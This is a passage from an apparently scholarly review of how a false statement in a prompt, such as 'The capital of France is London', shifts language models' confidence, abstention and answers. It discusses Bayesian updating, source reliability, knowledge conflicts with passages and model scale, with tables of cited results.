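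The threshold could also disappear when the instruction was worded differently, so it reflects the instruction as much as the model. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma declined less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma decline more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase for the main test.

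The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) extends this finding to Gemma 4 31B and isolates a direction in the hidden state that varies with stated confidence but not with token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along that direction raised abstention. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. A false statement could therefore lower the token probability of "Paris" without affecting whatever makes the model abstain.

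Kumaran and colleagues' results support a soft confidence threshold for questions a model is unsure of, when the prompt offers a way to decline and encourages its use. They don't show whether a contradiction can lower a model's confidence in a well-known fact enough to make it decline, because none of the prompts contained a false statement about the answer and the models got only 55% to 68% of the questions right in the first round.

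### False premises and unchanged confidence

A question can also contain a false statement, as in "Why did France make London its capital?" If false statements generally lowered confidence, models should be less confident when they answer such questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this in five tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, measuring confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token.

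He measures how well this confidence separates two groups by the chance that a random member of one scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For right and wrong answers to answerable questions, this ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 across models. He then tested the models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had a false premise. The models answered both kinds with nearly the same confidence, which separated them at only 0.50 to 0.58.

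Probes of the models' hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.73 at detecting false premises, so the hidden states contained some information about them. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, four of the models scored 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Even Qwen2.5-7B, one of the better models, rated most questions as sound, with an average soundness score of 0.93 on sound questions and 0.84 on those with a false premise.

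Confidence did respond to some questions that had no answer. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented and real countries, its confidence separated the two at 0.90. He suggests that the model is less confident about names it recognises as fictional, but fluently answers ordinary questions that contain a false premise. The sentence "The capital of France is London." contains only familiar names, so the results for invented countries are a poor guide to how it affects confidence.

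These results are compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' confidence thresholds. A model may decline to answer when its confidence is low and still accept a false premise, because the premise doesn't lower its confidence in the answer it gives. But Wagner compared different questions rather than the same question with and without the false premise, and the models may not have known the facts that the premises contradicted. His experiment shows that false statements can leave a model's confidence high, though it doesn't measure how much the model's confidence in any one fact fell.

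### How often models choose "Uncertain"

The most direct test of the conclusion is to contradict a model's answer and allow it to choose neither answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with eight models from 2023 in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They first recorded each model's answer to a question, then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. The model then chose between its original answer, the contradicting answer and "Uncertain". They kept only questions on which the model repeated its original answer when shown a passage supporting it.

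The questions came from two sets. PopQA asks for single facts, such as the director of a film, and StrategyQA asks true-or-false questions that require several facts, such as whether an NBA game could fit within the Six-Day War. The table gives the percentage of "Uncertain" choices for the three closed models.

| Question set and passages shown | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | PaLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, two contradicting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
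| PopQA, one on each side | 0.6 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| PopQA, two supporting | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| StrategyQA, two contradicting | 5.6 | 10.0 | 22.6 |
| StrategyQA, one on each side | 33.7 | 20.0 | 41.8 |
| StrategyQA, two supporting | 1.2 | 1.5 | 14.2 |

The models almost never chose "Uncertain" for single facts with only contradicting passages, which is the case closest to the sentence about London. They usually adopted the passages' answer instead. The five open models chose "Uncertain" even less often, at most 0.3% of the time on PopQA with any mix of passages and at most 4.3% on StrategyQA.

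When Llama2-7B adopted a contradicting answer, it was usually confident in it, which is further evidence against the hypothesis. Xie and colleagues compared the probabilities of the three answer options on 1,000 questions where the model had adopted the contradicting answer. The chosen answer had a probability of at least 95% in 91.3% of cases. This sample excludes questions on which the model chose "Uncertain", but with two contradicting passages it did so on only 0.1% of PopQA questions and no StrategyQA questions.

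The StrategyQA results fit the hypothesis better. ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" for a third of the questions when one passage supported its own answer and the other contradicted it, compared with 1.2% when both supported it. The option was available in both cases, so the conflict between the passages must have contributed to the difference. But the test always offered that option, so the results don't show whether the models would otherwise have hedged in their own words or picked a side.

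A model can also choose "Uncertain" without having low confidence in both answers. In another test, ChatGPT chose it for 72% of the PopQA questions when the only passage was irrelevant, but for 2.7% when the prompt also contained one supporting and one contradicting passage. With only an irrelevant passage, the model was told to answer "according to the given information", which didn't contain the answer. Choosing "Uncertain" therefore followed the instruction, whatever the model knew.

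These percentages also include questions that the models had originally got wrong. Without any passages, ChatGPT was right on 44.6% of the PopQA questions and wrong on 44.4%, and when it was wrong, the contradicting passage supported the true answer. The low rate of "Uncertain" on PopQA therefore combines cases where the passages contradicted a right answer with cases where they contradicted a wrong one. Since the overall rate with two contradicting passages never exceeded 1.8%, the models probably seldom abstained on facts they knew.

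### A step or a slope

If a fixed threshold governed these decisions, a model's behaviour should change abruptly at one level of confidence. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, provide data on how gradually uncertainty affects another decision, whether to give up an answer. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. To calculate the entropy of a model's answers to each question, they sampled 100 answers from each open model and 50 from GPT-5.4. Then they presented a new wrong option and asked the model to keep its first answer or switch.

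Models switched more often when their sampled answers had varied. On the economics questions, the average switching rate was 10.1% when all the samples agreed and 37.6% when they didn't. The difference was largest in Llama 3.3 70B, at 7.0% against 77.2%, while in GPT-5.4 it was 5.5% against 21.9%. Uncertainty made almost no difference in Olmo 3.1 32B on the business questions, where the rates were 4.9% and 4.6%.

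The fitted curves mostly rise smoothly with entropy, and there is no common point at which models start switching answers. Their shape also depends on the suggestion. For GPT-5.4, the switching rate rose at low entropy and then levelled off when the new option was plausible to the model, but rose only at higher entropy when it was implausible. Attributing the option to an expert, such as an attending physician, generally made switching more likely. A single threshold on the model's initial confidence can't explain this, because that confidence was the same whoever made the suggestion.

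The smoothness is partly a result of the method, since Guo and colleagues fitted logistic curves, which would blur a sharp step. Their category of complete certainty is also coarse, since an answer with a probability of 0.99 appears in all 100 samples about 37% of the time. Some switches that seem to start from certainty may therefore have started from slight doubt. The models also had no way to abstain, so the study shows that a less certain model switches to another answer more easily, but not that it would decline to answer if it could.

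A smooth curve over many questions could still hide a sharp threshold on each one, if the thresholds differ. When a program always takes the most probable option, its decision changes abruptly once declining becomes more probable than the best answer, so the probability of declining is more informative than the decision. In Kumaran and colleagues' test with instructed confidence levels, GPT-4o's probability of declining fell by an average of 0.084 for every 20 points of first-round confidence, and rose by 0.066 for every 20 points added to the required level. These results and the soft thresholds in the table suggest that the probability of declining changes gradually.

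### Results that would refute the hypothesis

The evidence is against the hypothesis as a general account of how models respond to a single persuasive falsehood, because they usually adopt the false answer outright. The hypothesis could still hold for weak falsehoods or mixed evidence, in models that have learned to decline. To test this, researchers would need to present false statements of increasing strength about facts the model knows, let it decline to answer, and measure the probability of every answer. They would first have to estimate the model's threshold on other questions, without false statements, so that they couldn't choose it afterwards to fit the result.

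The hypothesis would be wrong if the model kept answering when both "Paris" and "London" were below the confidence threshold. It would also be wrong if abstention kept rising with the strength of the falsehood after "London" had passed the threshold. The model would then be abstaining because it had detected a contradiction, not because it lacked a confident answer. Steering could help separate these causes. If raising the model's confidence in "Paris" or "London" above the threshold didn't reduce abstention, low confidence couldn't be the cause.

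## How much confidence a false statement should cost

Someone who is nearly sure that Paris is the capital of France should become slightly less sure after reading otherwise in a good encyclopedia, so a drop in confidence isn't necessarily a fault. To call a drop too large or too small, we need to know how large it should have been, and the standard way to calculate that is Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

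The rule starts with the odds between two answers and multiplies them by a number that describes the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{Paris} \mid s)}{P(\text{London} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{London})} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{Paris})}{P(s \mid \text{London})}$$

Here $s$ is the statement that London is the capital. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the source would make that statement if Paris were the capital, divided by the probability that it would if London were. As an invented example, suppose a reader gives Paris a probability of 0.999 and London 0.001, and the source says London 90% of the time if London is the capital and 1% of the time if Paris is. The statement then cuts the odds for Paris by a factor of 90, from 999 to 1 to about 11 to 1, which lowers its probability to about 0.92. Falling to 0.50 would be too large a change given this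 evidence, and staying at 0.999 too small.

If a source would name London equally often whether the capital is Paris or London, as a program that inserts random city names would, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's confidence shouldn't change. The statement should make London the more probable answer only if the source would name London less than 0.09% of the time when Paris is the capital.

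The same source should have a much larger effect on a less certain reader. In the earlier baseline, Paris has a probability of 0.95, London 0.01 and all other answers together 0.04. If the source names London 1% of the time when London isn't the capital, Paris should fall to 0.50 and London should rise to 0.48. A near-even split can therefore be the correct response to a false statement. The log odds of Paris over London fall by 4.5 in both cases, but the better-known fact loses far less probability. This is a reason to expect models to keep more confidence in familiar facts, but only some of the models described earlier did.

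Nobody knows the right likelihood ratio for a bare sentence in a prompt, so Bayes' rule can't determine exactly how far the probability of "Paris" should fall in most experiments. It still makes some predictions. Irrelevant text should change nothing. A reliable source should lower confidence in the original answer more than an unreliable one. The order of the evidence shouldn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. A second, independent source as reliable as the first should lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.92 to 0.11, but a second copy of the first report should leave it at 0.92.

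### What is true and what the text will say next

The calculation above is about the capital of France, whereas a base model predicts the next word, which also depends on the kind of text it is continuing. After "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is", an alternative-history novel would probably continue with "London", and so would a page whose author is mistaken. Suppose 70% of texts that open this way repeat "London" and the rest correct it to "Paris". A perfect predictor would give "London" 0.70 and "Paris" 0.30, even if the training text left no doubt about the real capital. This drop in the probability of "Paris" is correct for predicting the text, but it is far larger than the drop in confidence that the false statement justifies.

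Some prompts, such as the earlier ones that began with "Assume" or "Redefine", explicitly tell the model to suppose something, so following them isn't a mistake. When a prompt contains only a false sentence, it's unclear whether the model should answer as if the sentence were true or answer from what it knows. Jeripity Venkata found with GPT-5.5 that a short instruction can make this clear.

Patterns in how people write can affect a model's answer even when the prompt contains no claim. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added phrases such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" after trivia questions and let GPT-3 finish the sentence. The phrases named no answer, so they were not evidence for or against one, yet GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedges and 40% after expressions of certainty. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" cut accuracy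 to 14%, while many other phrases left it at 100%.

Zhou and colleagues found a possible reason in a popular training dataset, where hedges tended to appear in the answers on question-and-answer websites and expressions of certainty in the questions. A hedge may therefore make the prompt look more like the start of a good answer. Hedges made GPT-3 more accurate but also a little less confident, spreading its probabilities out slightly. On one set of trivia questions, its right answers had an average probability of 53% after hedges and 55% after expressions of certainty. The gap in accuracy between hedges and emphatic phrases was smaller in GPT-4, at about 3 points, than in GPT-3, at nearly 8.

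### Updates checked against a model's own estimates

Researchers can get the missing likelihood ratio from the model itself. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, calculates the belief they imply, and compares it with the belief the model states after seeing the evidence. This tests whether the model is consistent with itself, but not whether it trusts the source as much as it should.

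Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made a similar comparison using the token probabilities of base models. In one example, the evidence was "I prefer reading social observers" and the text continued "My favourite author is", followed by either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured how much the evidence shifted the log-odds between the two names and compared this with the shift implied by the probabilities the model assigned to the evidence after each name.

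The models updated too little. If the observed shifts had matched the expected ones, the slope between them would have been 1, but it ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 for the ten models in the paper's main table. Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 0.46, so evidence that should divide the odds by 90 would divide them by about 8. Imran and colleagues suspect that the models updated too little partly because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the names.

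*AutoDiscovery* (2025) found the opposite error. It gave a language model 25 facts supporting a hypothesis the model strongly believed and 25 contradicting it. Balanced evidence should leave a strong belief mostly in place, but the model's probability dropped to 0.51. Explicitly combining its earlier belief with its reading of the evidence gave a probability of 0.74. The paper suggests that instruction-tuning is a likely cause of this overreliance on the prompt.

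The order of the evidence matters too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models in simulated trials generally responded more to stronger evidence, as they should. But their probability of convicting fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told them to update by Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. None of these results concerns a well-known fact, but they make it unlikely that a single correction, such as one that assumes models always give in too easily, would fit every case.

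### Contradicting passages and irrelevant ones

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested Bayesian predictions on questions the model does know something about. They took science questions, trivia and school mathematics problems, each with a supporting passage, and altered the passages in five ways. In the first four, they reversed every sentence, kept only about half of the sentences, added reversed versions of half the sentences to the original, or swapped in the passage from another question. The fifth version still reached the right answer, but by a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning.

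The three measures of confidence were a number the model stated, token probability, and agreement between samples. The table shows stated confidence and accuracy on the science questions, in percent.

| Passage | GPT-3.5, confidence | GPT-3.5, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence | GPT-4o, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Original | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Half of the original | 92.8 | 77.0 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
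| Original plus reversed sentences | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Every sentence reversed | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| From another question | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| Right answer for bad reasons | 83.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. But irrelevant passages lowered stated confidence more than passages that contradicted the answer, which is the clearest departure from Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5's confidence fell by 13.7 points after an irrelevant passage and by 2.4 points after a contradictory one. When the irrelevant passage came from an entirely different field, confidence and accuracy moved back towards their levels without a passage. This suggests that the models had trouble identifying irrelevant passages on related subjects. A fall in confidence after a false statement may therefore have little to do with the contradiction. Unrelated true sentences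 revealed the same problem in the accuracy tests.

Contradiction alone had no consistent effect on confidence. Across models and datasets, accuracy fell significantly when every sentence was reversed, but stated confidence fell significantly only for GPT-4o. On the mathematics problems, reversed reasoning raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Kim and colleagues interpret the usual small decline in confidence as confusion between the passage and the model's knowledge. Their averages can't confirm this because, as with the health questions described earlier, they measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave and include questions it got wrong without a passage.

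In a second test, every passage contained the right answer, and the researchers varied the quality of the evidence, for instance by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous post. Better evidence raised stated confidence and agreement between samples, but not token probability, so whether a model appears to account for reliability can depend on how confidence is measured. When stated confidence was the measure, both models were less accurate after passages attributed to authoritative sources than after those attributed to anonymous ones.

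### Who makes the false claim

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test with known facts. The paper is mainly about a proposed indicator of consciousness, but its experiments vary who makes a false claim about a fact from the CounterFact dataset. They include only questions that the model answered correctly without a contradiction.

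The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's hidden states, rather than its token probability. After the model wrote out some reasoning, they took hidden states from that run, inserted them one at a time into a second run with the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked which answer the resulting text mentioned. The score is the share of hidden states that produced the original answer minus the share that produced the stated one, so a positive score favours the original answer. The table gives median scores.

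| Text added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Neutral mention of the rival answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False claim, no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False claim, instruction to trust own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
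| False claim, instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The neutral mention, as in "Ankara is a city. What is the capital of Afghanistan?", is a control for copying. Its first sentence gives no information about Afghanistan, so it should not change the score. It lowered the score by 0.11 in Gemma and 0.12 in Llama, compared with 0.80 and 0.40 for the false claim. Naming the rival could therefore account for about 14% of the false claim's effect in Gemma and 30% in Llama. The rest depends on what the false sentence claims, or at least on its form as a direct answer.

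More reliable sources moved the score further, as they should, but the differences were small. The anonymous Reddit post moved it about four fifths as far as the encyclopedia did, and a claim with no source moved it almost as far as the encyclopedia. The warning about unreliable memory should have weakened the model's prior belief, but it barely changed the score. Because the scores aren't probabilities, we can't tell from them whether the encyclopedia lowered the model's confidence by the right amount. The scores may also rise whenever the written reasoning discusses a claim, even to reject it, though the researchers averaged over many positions to limit this.

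Models may give more weight to sources when they have no knowledge of their own. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) used invented cases in which two sources disagreed, and found that models clearly preferred the more credible source, even when they could abstain. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) also used invented cases, but told the model that one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the records and measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved.

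If there are only two possible answers and past records predict future accuracy, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of the better source's claim. A model that always picks the more probable answer should then reverse its choice every time, a shift of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol shifted by the full 100 points, Kimi-K2.6 by 88.3, Claude Opus 4.7 by 33.0, GPT-5.4 by 6.3 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.0. When asked, all five identified the better record at least 98.8% of the time, so a failure to recognise it doesn't explain the small shifts.

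Zhang and colleagues also tested repetition separately from independent support. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker relay the same underlying record shifted them by 5.7. When the second speaker had a separate record, the shift was 58.7 points. This pattern is close to what Bayes' rule requires, unlike the strong effect of repetition on the Pythia models described earlier. A source's record shifted the same Qwen model's choices by only 1.0 point. Restating the relevant facts before the decision raised that effect to 25.6 points, and adding a written rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4.

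### Plausible passages that the model should ignore

An implausible claim should lower a model's confidence less than a plausible one because its prior probability is lower. *Task Matters* tested this with passages that contradicted a model's consistent answers. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. In one version of the task, the model was instructed to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge.

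When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contained an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. Bayes' rule predicts that a plausible contradiction will lower confidence more, but under those instructions neither passage should have had any effect. The model's own knowledge also influenced its answers when it had to answer from the passage alone. Its accuracy on that task was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its original answer.

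GPT-5.5 resisted false sentences much better when Jeripity Venkata gave it a similar instruction, but his sentences were short and mostly about films and books. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* came from real documents and addressed questions with at least two defensible answers. The "right" answer was the one the model started with. A model that changed its answer after reading such a passage didn't follow the instruction, but its new belief wasn't necessarily worse.

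Repeating a plausible passage improved answers on the passage-only task about as much as adding an explanation of why the passage was right, even though only the explanation could add new evidence.

### Weighing the prompt by how often it is right

The likelihood ratio depends on where the added text comes from, and no single prompt shows that. A company's checked database and a random web page can contain the same sentence. *Don't Pick a Winner* therefore proposes that users supply the missing number. When the prompt's answer and the model's own answer disagree, it writes the odds between them as

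$$\ln \frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \ln \frac{P(C)}{P(M)} + \ln \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid M)}$$

Here $C$ means that the prompt's answer is right, $M$ means that the model's answer is right, and $E$ is everything the system can observe about the two answers. This is Bayes' rule again, written in logarithms, so the terms are added instead of multiplied. The first term on the right depends on how reliable prompts are in the setting, and the second depends on evidence about the case at hand.

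Most existing methods decide in advance what to trust, for example by always favouring the prompt. With a Qwen model, methods that followed the prompt scored between 64 and 72 when it was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong, where the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Because a fixed method always behaves the same way, its average score changes linearly with the share of prompts that are reliable. A system that knows this share can switch its behaviour and do at least as well as a fixed method, whatever the share is.

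Measuring how far the prompt shifts the model's probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a large shift shows that the two conflict but not which is right. AdaCAD, an existing method, measures the distance between the model's probability distributions with and without the prompt, and gives the prompt more weight when that distance is larger. When Llama-3.1-8B read a wrong prompt, the distance averaged 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it didn't. On questions it knew, Llama answered 70% of the wrong prompts incorrectly with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

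The proposed system first has the model write down relevant facts from memory in six separate runs. A small trained network estimates how reliable each fact is. The model then gives two answers, one from the prompt and one from its own knowledge, and a classifier assigns each a probability. The user enters $\pi$, the share of prompts expected to be right, and the system adjusts the probability of every answer that came from the prompt. That share was 0.25 in the classifier's training data. If the classifier gives the prompt's answer a probability of 0.60 and the user enters 0.10, the odds shrink by a factor of 3 and the probability drops to 0.33. If the user enters 0.90, the probability rises to 0.98.

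The system answers only if its best candidate has a probability above 0.5. This threshold follows from scoring a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0. An answer with probability $q$ then has an expected score of $2q - 1$, which is positive only when $q$ is above 0.5. A larger penalty for wrong answers would require a higher threshold.

With the notes, Qwen correctly answered 67.0% of known questions after a wrong prompt and Llama 32.2%, compared with roughly a tenth for either model without them. On the full development set, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, against 29.4 and 27.5 for the best competing method. When the researchers varied the share of right prompts and gave the system the true share, it was never significantly worse than the best competitor. The competing methods didn't have this information, so part of the system's advantage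 comes from it.

The results were weaker on new material. On ClashEval, Llama with the new system scored −29.1, better than most alternatives but well behind a method that ignored the document and scored −9.5. Ignoring the document works well on ClashEval because 89% of the documents contain altered facts. The classifier was also badly overconfident there, giving an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, where Qwen was usually wrong without help, the system scored 2.0, while letting the model read the document without the system scored 11.4. Setting $\pi$ high could recover most of that difference, but the user would have to know beforehand that the documents were more trustworthy than the model.

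## Whether larger and more capable models lose more confidence

The hypothesis tested here is that more capable models lose more confidence in a fact when they read a statement that contradicts it. Under Bayes' rule, a false statement should lower confidence by fewer percentage points when a fact is firmly held than when it is weakly held. Larger models know more facts and tend to hold them more firmly, so they might instead lose less confidence. Since 2022, researchers have published results on both sides, partly because they measure the loss differently and choose different facts and tasks. Capability, meaning how well a model does on tests, depends on its training as well as its size, which is the number of weights in the network.

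### How the measure can decide the ranking

In an invented example, a false statement lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.40 to 0.20 in a weak model and from 0.95 to 0.70 in a strong one.

| | Weak model | Strong model | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.95 → 0.70 | |
| Fall in percentage points | 20 | 25 | Strong |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.98 | 2.10 | Strong |
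| Share of the starting probability lost | 50% | 26% | Weak |

The weak model also loses more confidence than the strong one when the loss is measured as a fall in log-probability (0.69 versus 0.31) rather than as a share. If we count changed answers instead, the weak model may be the only one affected. The strong model still gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70, so that remains its most probable answer, but the weak model gives it only 0.20, so another answer could easily be more probable.

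The starting probability also limits the possible loss, to 40 points for the weak model and 95 for the strong one. If the statement instead lowered the log-odds by 1.5 in both models, the weak one would lose 27 points and end at 0.13, and the strong one would lose 14 and end at 0.81. Bayes' rule predicts a similar pattern, so log-odds are better for comparing how strongly a statement affects two models. To estimate how often a user who samples answers would stop seeing "Paris", it is better to use percentage points.

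Testing both models on the same known facts would ensure that neither model's facts were more obscure. If both models also started at the same probability on a fact, every measure would rank them the same way on that fact, because only their final probabilities could differ. Such facts are hard to find. Where a weak model starts at 0.95, a strong one may start at 0.999, and the few facts on which both start at 0.95 may be unusual for the strong model. Most of the experiments below test each model on its own set of known facts.

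### Early evidence that larger models change more

In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2022, expanded in 2023) gave an early report that firmer knowledge goes with larger shifts. They tested five models on sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. To control for word association, they added "In reality" to the second sentence, which makes "fish" the sensible ending again although "vegetarians" is still in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of a large set of generated sentences in which each model preferred the word that fits the imagined world.

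| Model | Second sentence alone | After the "if" sentence | After the "if" sentence, with "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 14.7 | 71.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-2 | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 35.2 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| MPNet | 36.6 | 66.9 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 47.2 | 61.4 | 57.3 |

GPT-3 had the strongest initial preference for the true word, and its preference also shifted the most. It was the only model whose preference largely returned to the true word after "In reality", so the others seem to have relied mostly on word association. "In reality" had a much weaker effect on GPT-3 in a smaller set of hand-written sentences, where it lowered the model's preference for the imagined world only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

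On the hand-written sentences in the 2022 version, GPT-3, RoBERTa and MPNet had the strongest initial preferences for the true word and shifted the most. Their starting points explain part of the difference in shift. RoBERTa and GPT-2 both ended at 53.1%, so RoBERTa shifted more only because it started at 21.9% and GPT-2 started at 40.6%.

Li, Yu and Ettinger also found that a model's knowledge of an item correlated with its preference for the imagined world, with coefficients between 0.61 and 0.91 in the 2023 version. They take this to mean that firmer knowledge makes a fact easier to override. However, they describe both quantities as the log-probability of "cabbages" minus that of "fish". If they calculated them that way, a positive correlation means that the more a model favoured "fish" before the "if" sentence, the more it tended to favour "fish" after it, which contradicts their conclusion.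 The correlation supports their conclusion only if they reversed the subtraction for one of the two quantities, and their description leaves this unclear. The "if" sentence also describes an imagined world, so a model that chooses "cabbages" hasn't necessarily lost confidence in what cats eat.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models worked examples with reversed labels. A prompt might show 16 positive film reviews labelled "negative" and 16 negative ones labelled "positive", followed by a new review to classify. Small models mostly kept to the labels' normal meanings, while large ones adopted the reversed meanings. Across the tasks with two labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

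The cleanest evidence that size matters comes from Google's PaLM models, which had the same training data and procedure at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. With every label reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Size alone did not have this effect in OpenAI's original GPT-3 family, where even the largest model, at an estimated 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance.

Another test by Wei and colleagues suggests why small models didn't adopt the reversed labels. When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. So small models are worse at learning a rule from examples, and their failure to adopt reversed labels isn't good evidence that their knowledge is hard to override. Repeating "London" from a false sentence doesn't require learning a rule, and even the smallest Pythia model readily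 did it.

A later test of small models is consistent with this. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), 51.6% of answers on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another matched the reversed labels, about what guessing would give. The paper also stresses that no answer matched both the true label and the reversed label. This is little evidence about the models, because the true and reversed labels always differ when there are only two labels and every one is reversed.

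### Different models, different known facts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the loss of known facts. They used passages from a set of real search questions and replaced the right answer with a random name of the same type. In one example, an unknown performer called Bosco replaced Lady Gaga as the star of a Super Bowl halftime show. They measured resistance by the memorization ratio:

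$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the reply contains the original answer, and $p_s$ is how often it contains the substituted one. A ratio of 0 means the model always follows the passage.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, with 0.3, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. On questions that each model could answer without a passage, larger models generally gave up their known answers more readily when a passage contradicted them. On the full set of questions, larger models instead repeated memorised answers more often. They attribute this to larger models having memorised more answers.

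The first trend may also come from the choice of questions. From smallest to largest, the models knew 121, 132, 756 and 2,773 of the answers. The 121 that the smallest model knew are probably among the most familiar, while the 2,773 must include many more obscure ones. Suppose every model keeps its answer on 60% of familiar facts and 20% of obscure ones. A small model that knows only 100 familiar facts has a ratio of 60%. A large model that knows the same 100 and another 300 obscure ones has a ratio of 30%, even though both models react to the same fact in the same way. Comparing all four models on the facts the smallest one knew would show how much of the trend remains.

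The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. The 175-billion-parameter model's ratio was 35.2% with a plain question, but fell to 11.0% when Zhou, Zhang and colleagues attributed the passage to "Bob" and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The new wording made clear that the question was about the passage rather than the world, but gave the model no further reason to believe the passage. Part of the resistance to the passage under the plain question therefore probably came from how the models interpreted the question.

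### False examples about other facts

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, separated the effect of a model's knowledge from the effect of its size more directly. Each test prompt contained ten questions with answers, followed by a new question. The ten answers were either all right or all wrong but of the right type, such as "United States Marine Corps" for a man who served in the Royal Navy. None of the ten answers contradicted the answer to the new question.

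The wrong examples reduced accuracy most in some of the best models. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 52.45% to 29.45% in LLaMA-65B, from 53.45% to 37.05% in Falcon-180B and from 48.9% to 43.2% in LLaMA-33B. Smaller models hardly changed, even though LLaMA-7B answered 35.05% correctly with good examples and so could have dropped much further. Falcon-180B is nearly three times the size of LLaMA-65B and started at almost the same accuracy, but its accuracy fell less.

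Yuan and colleagues then chose the examples by whether the model knew the right answers. LLaMA-65B's accuracy fell to 26.60% when ten examples gave wrong answers to questions the model knew, but only to 42.90% when they gave wrong answers to questions it didn't know. The model was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

More examples brought out the same difference in other models:

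| Model and number of wrong examples | Accuracy, examples it knew (%) | Accuracy, examples it didn't know (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, 10 | 41.60 | 41.30 |
| text-davinci-002, 20 | 34.10 | 42.80 |
| text-davinci-002, 32 | 29.95 | 40.55 |
| LLaMA-13B, 32 | 24.45 | 40.80 |

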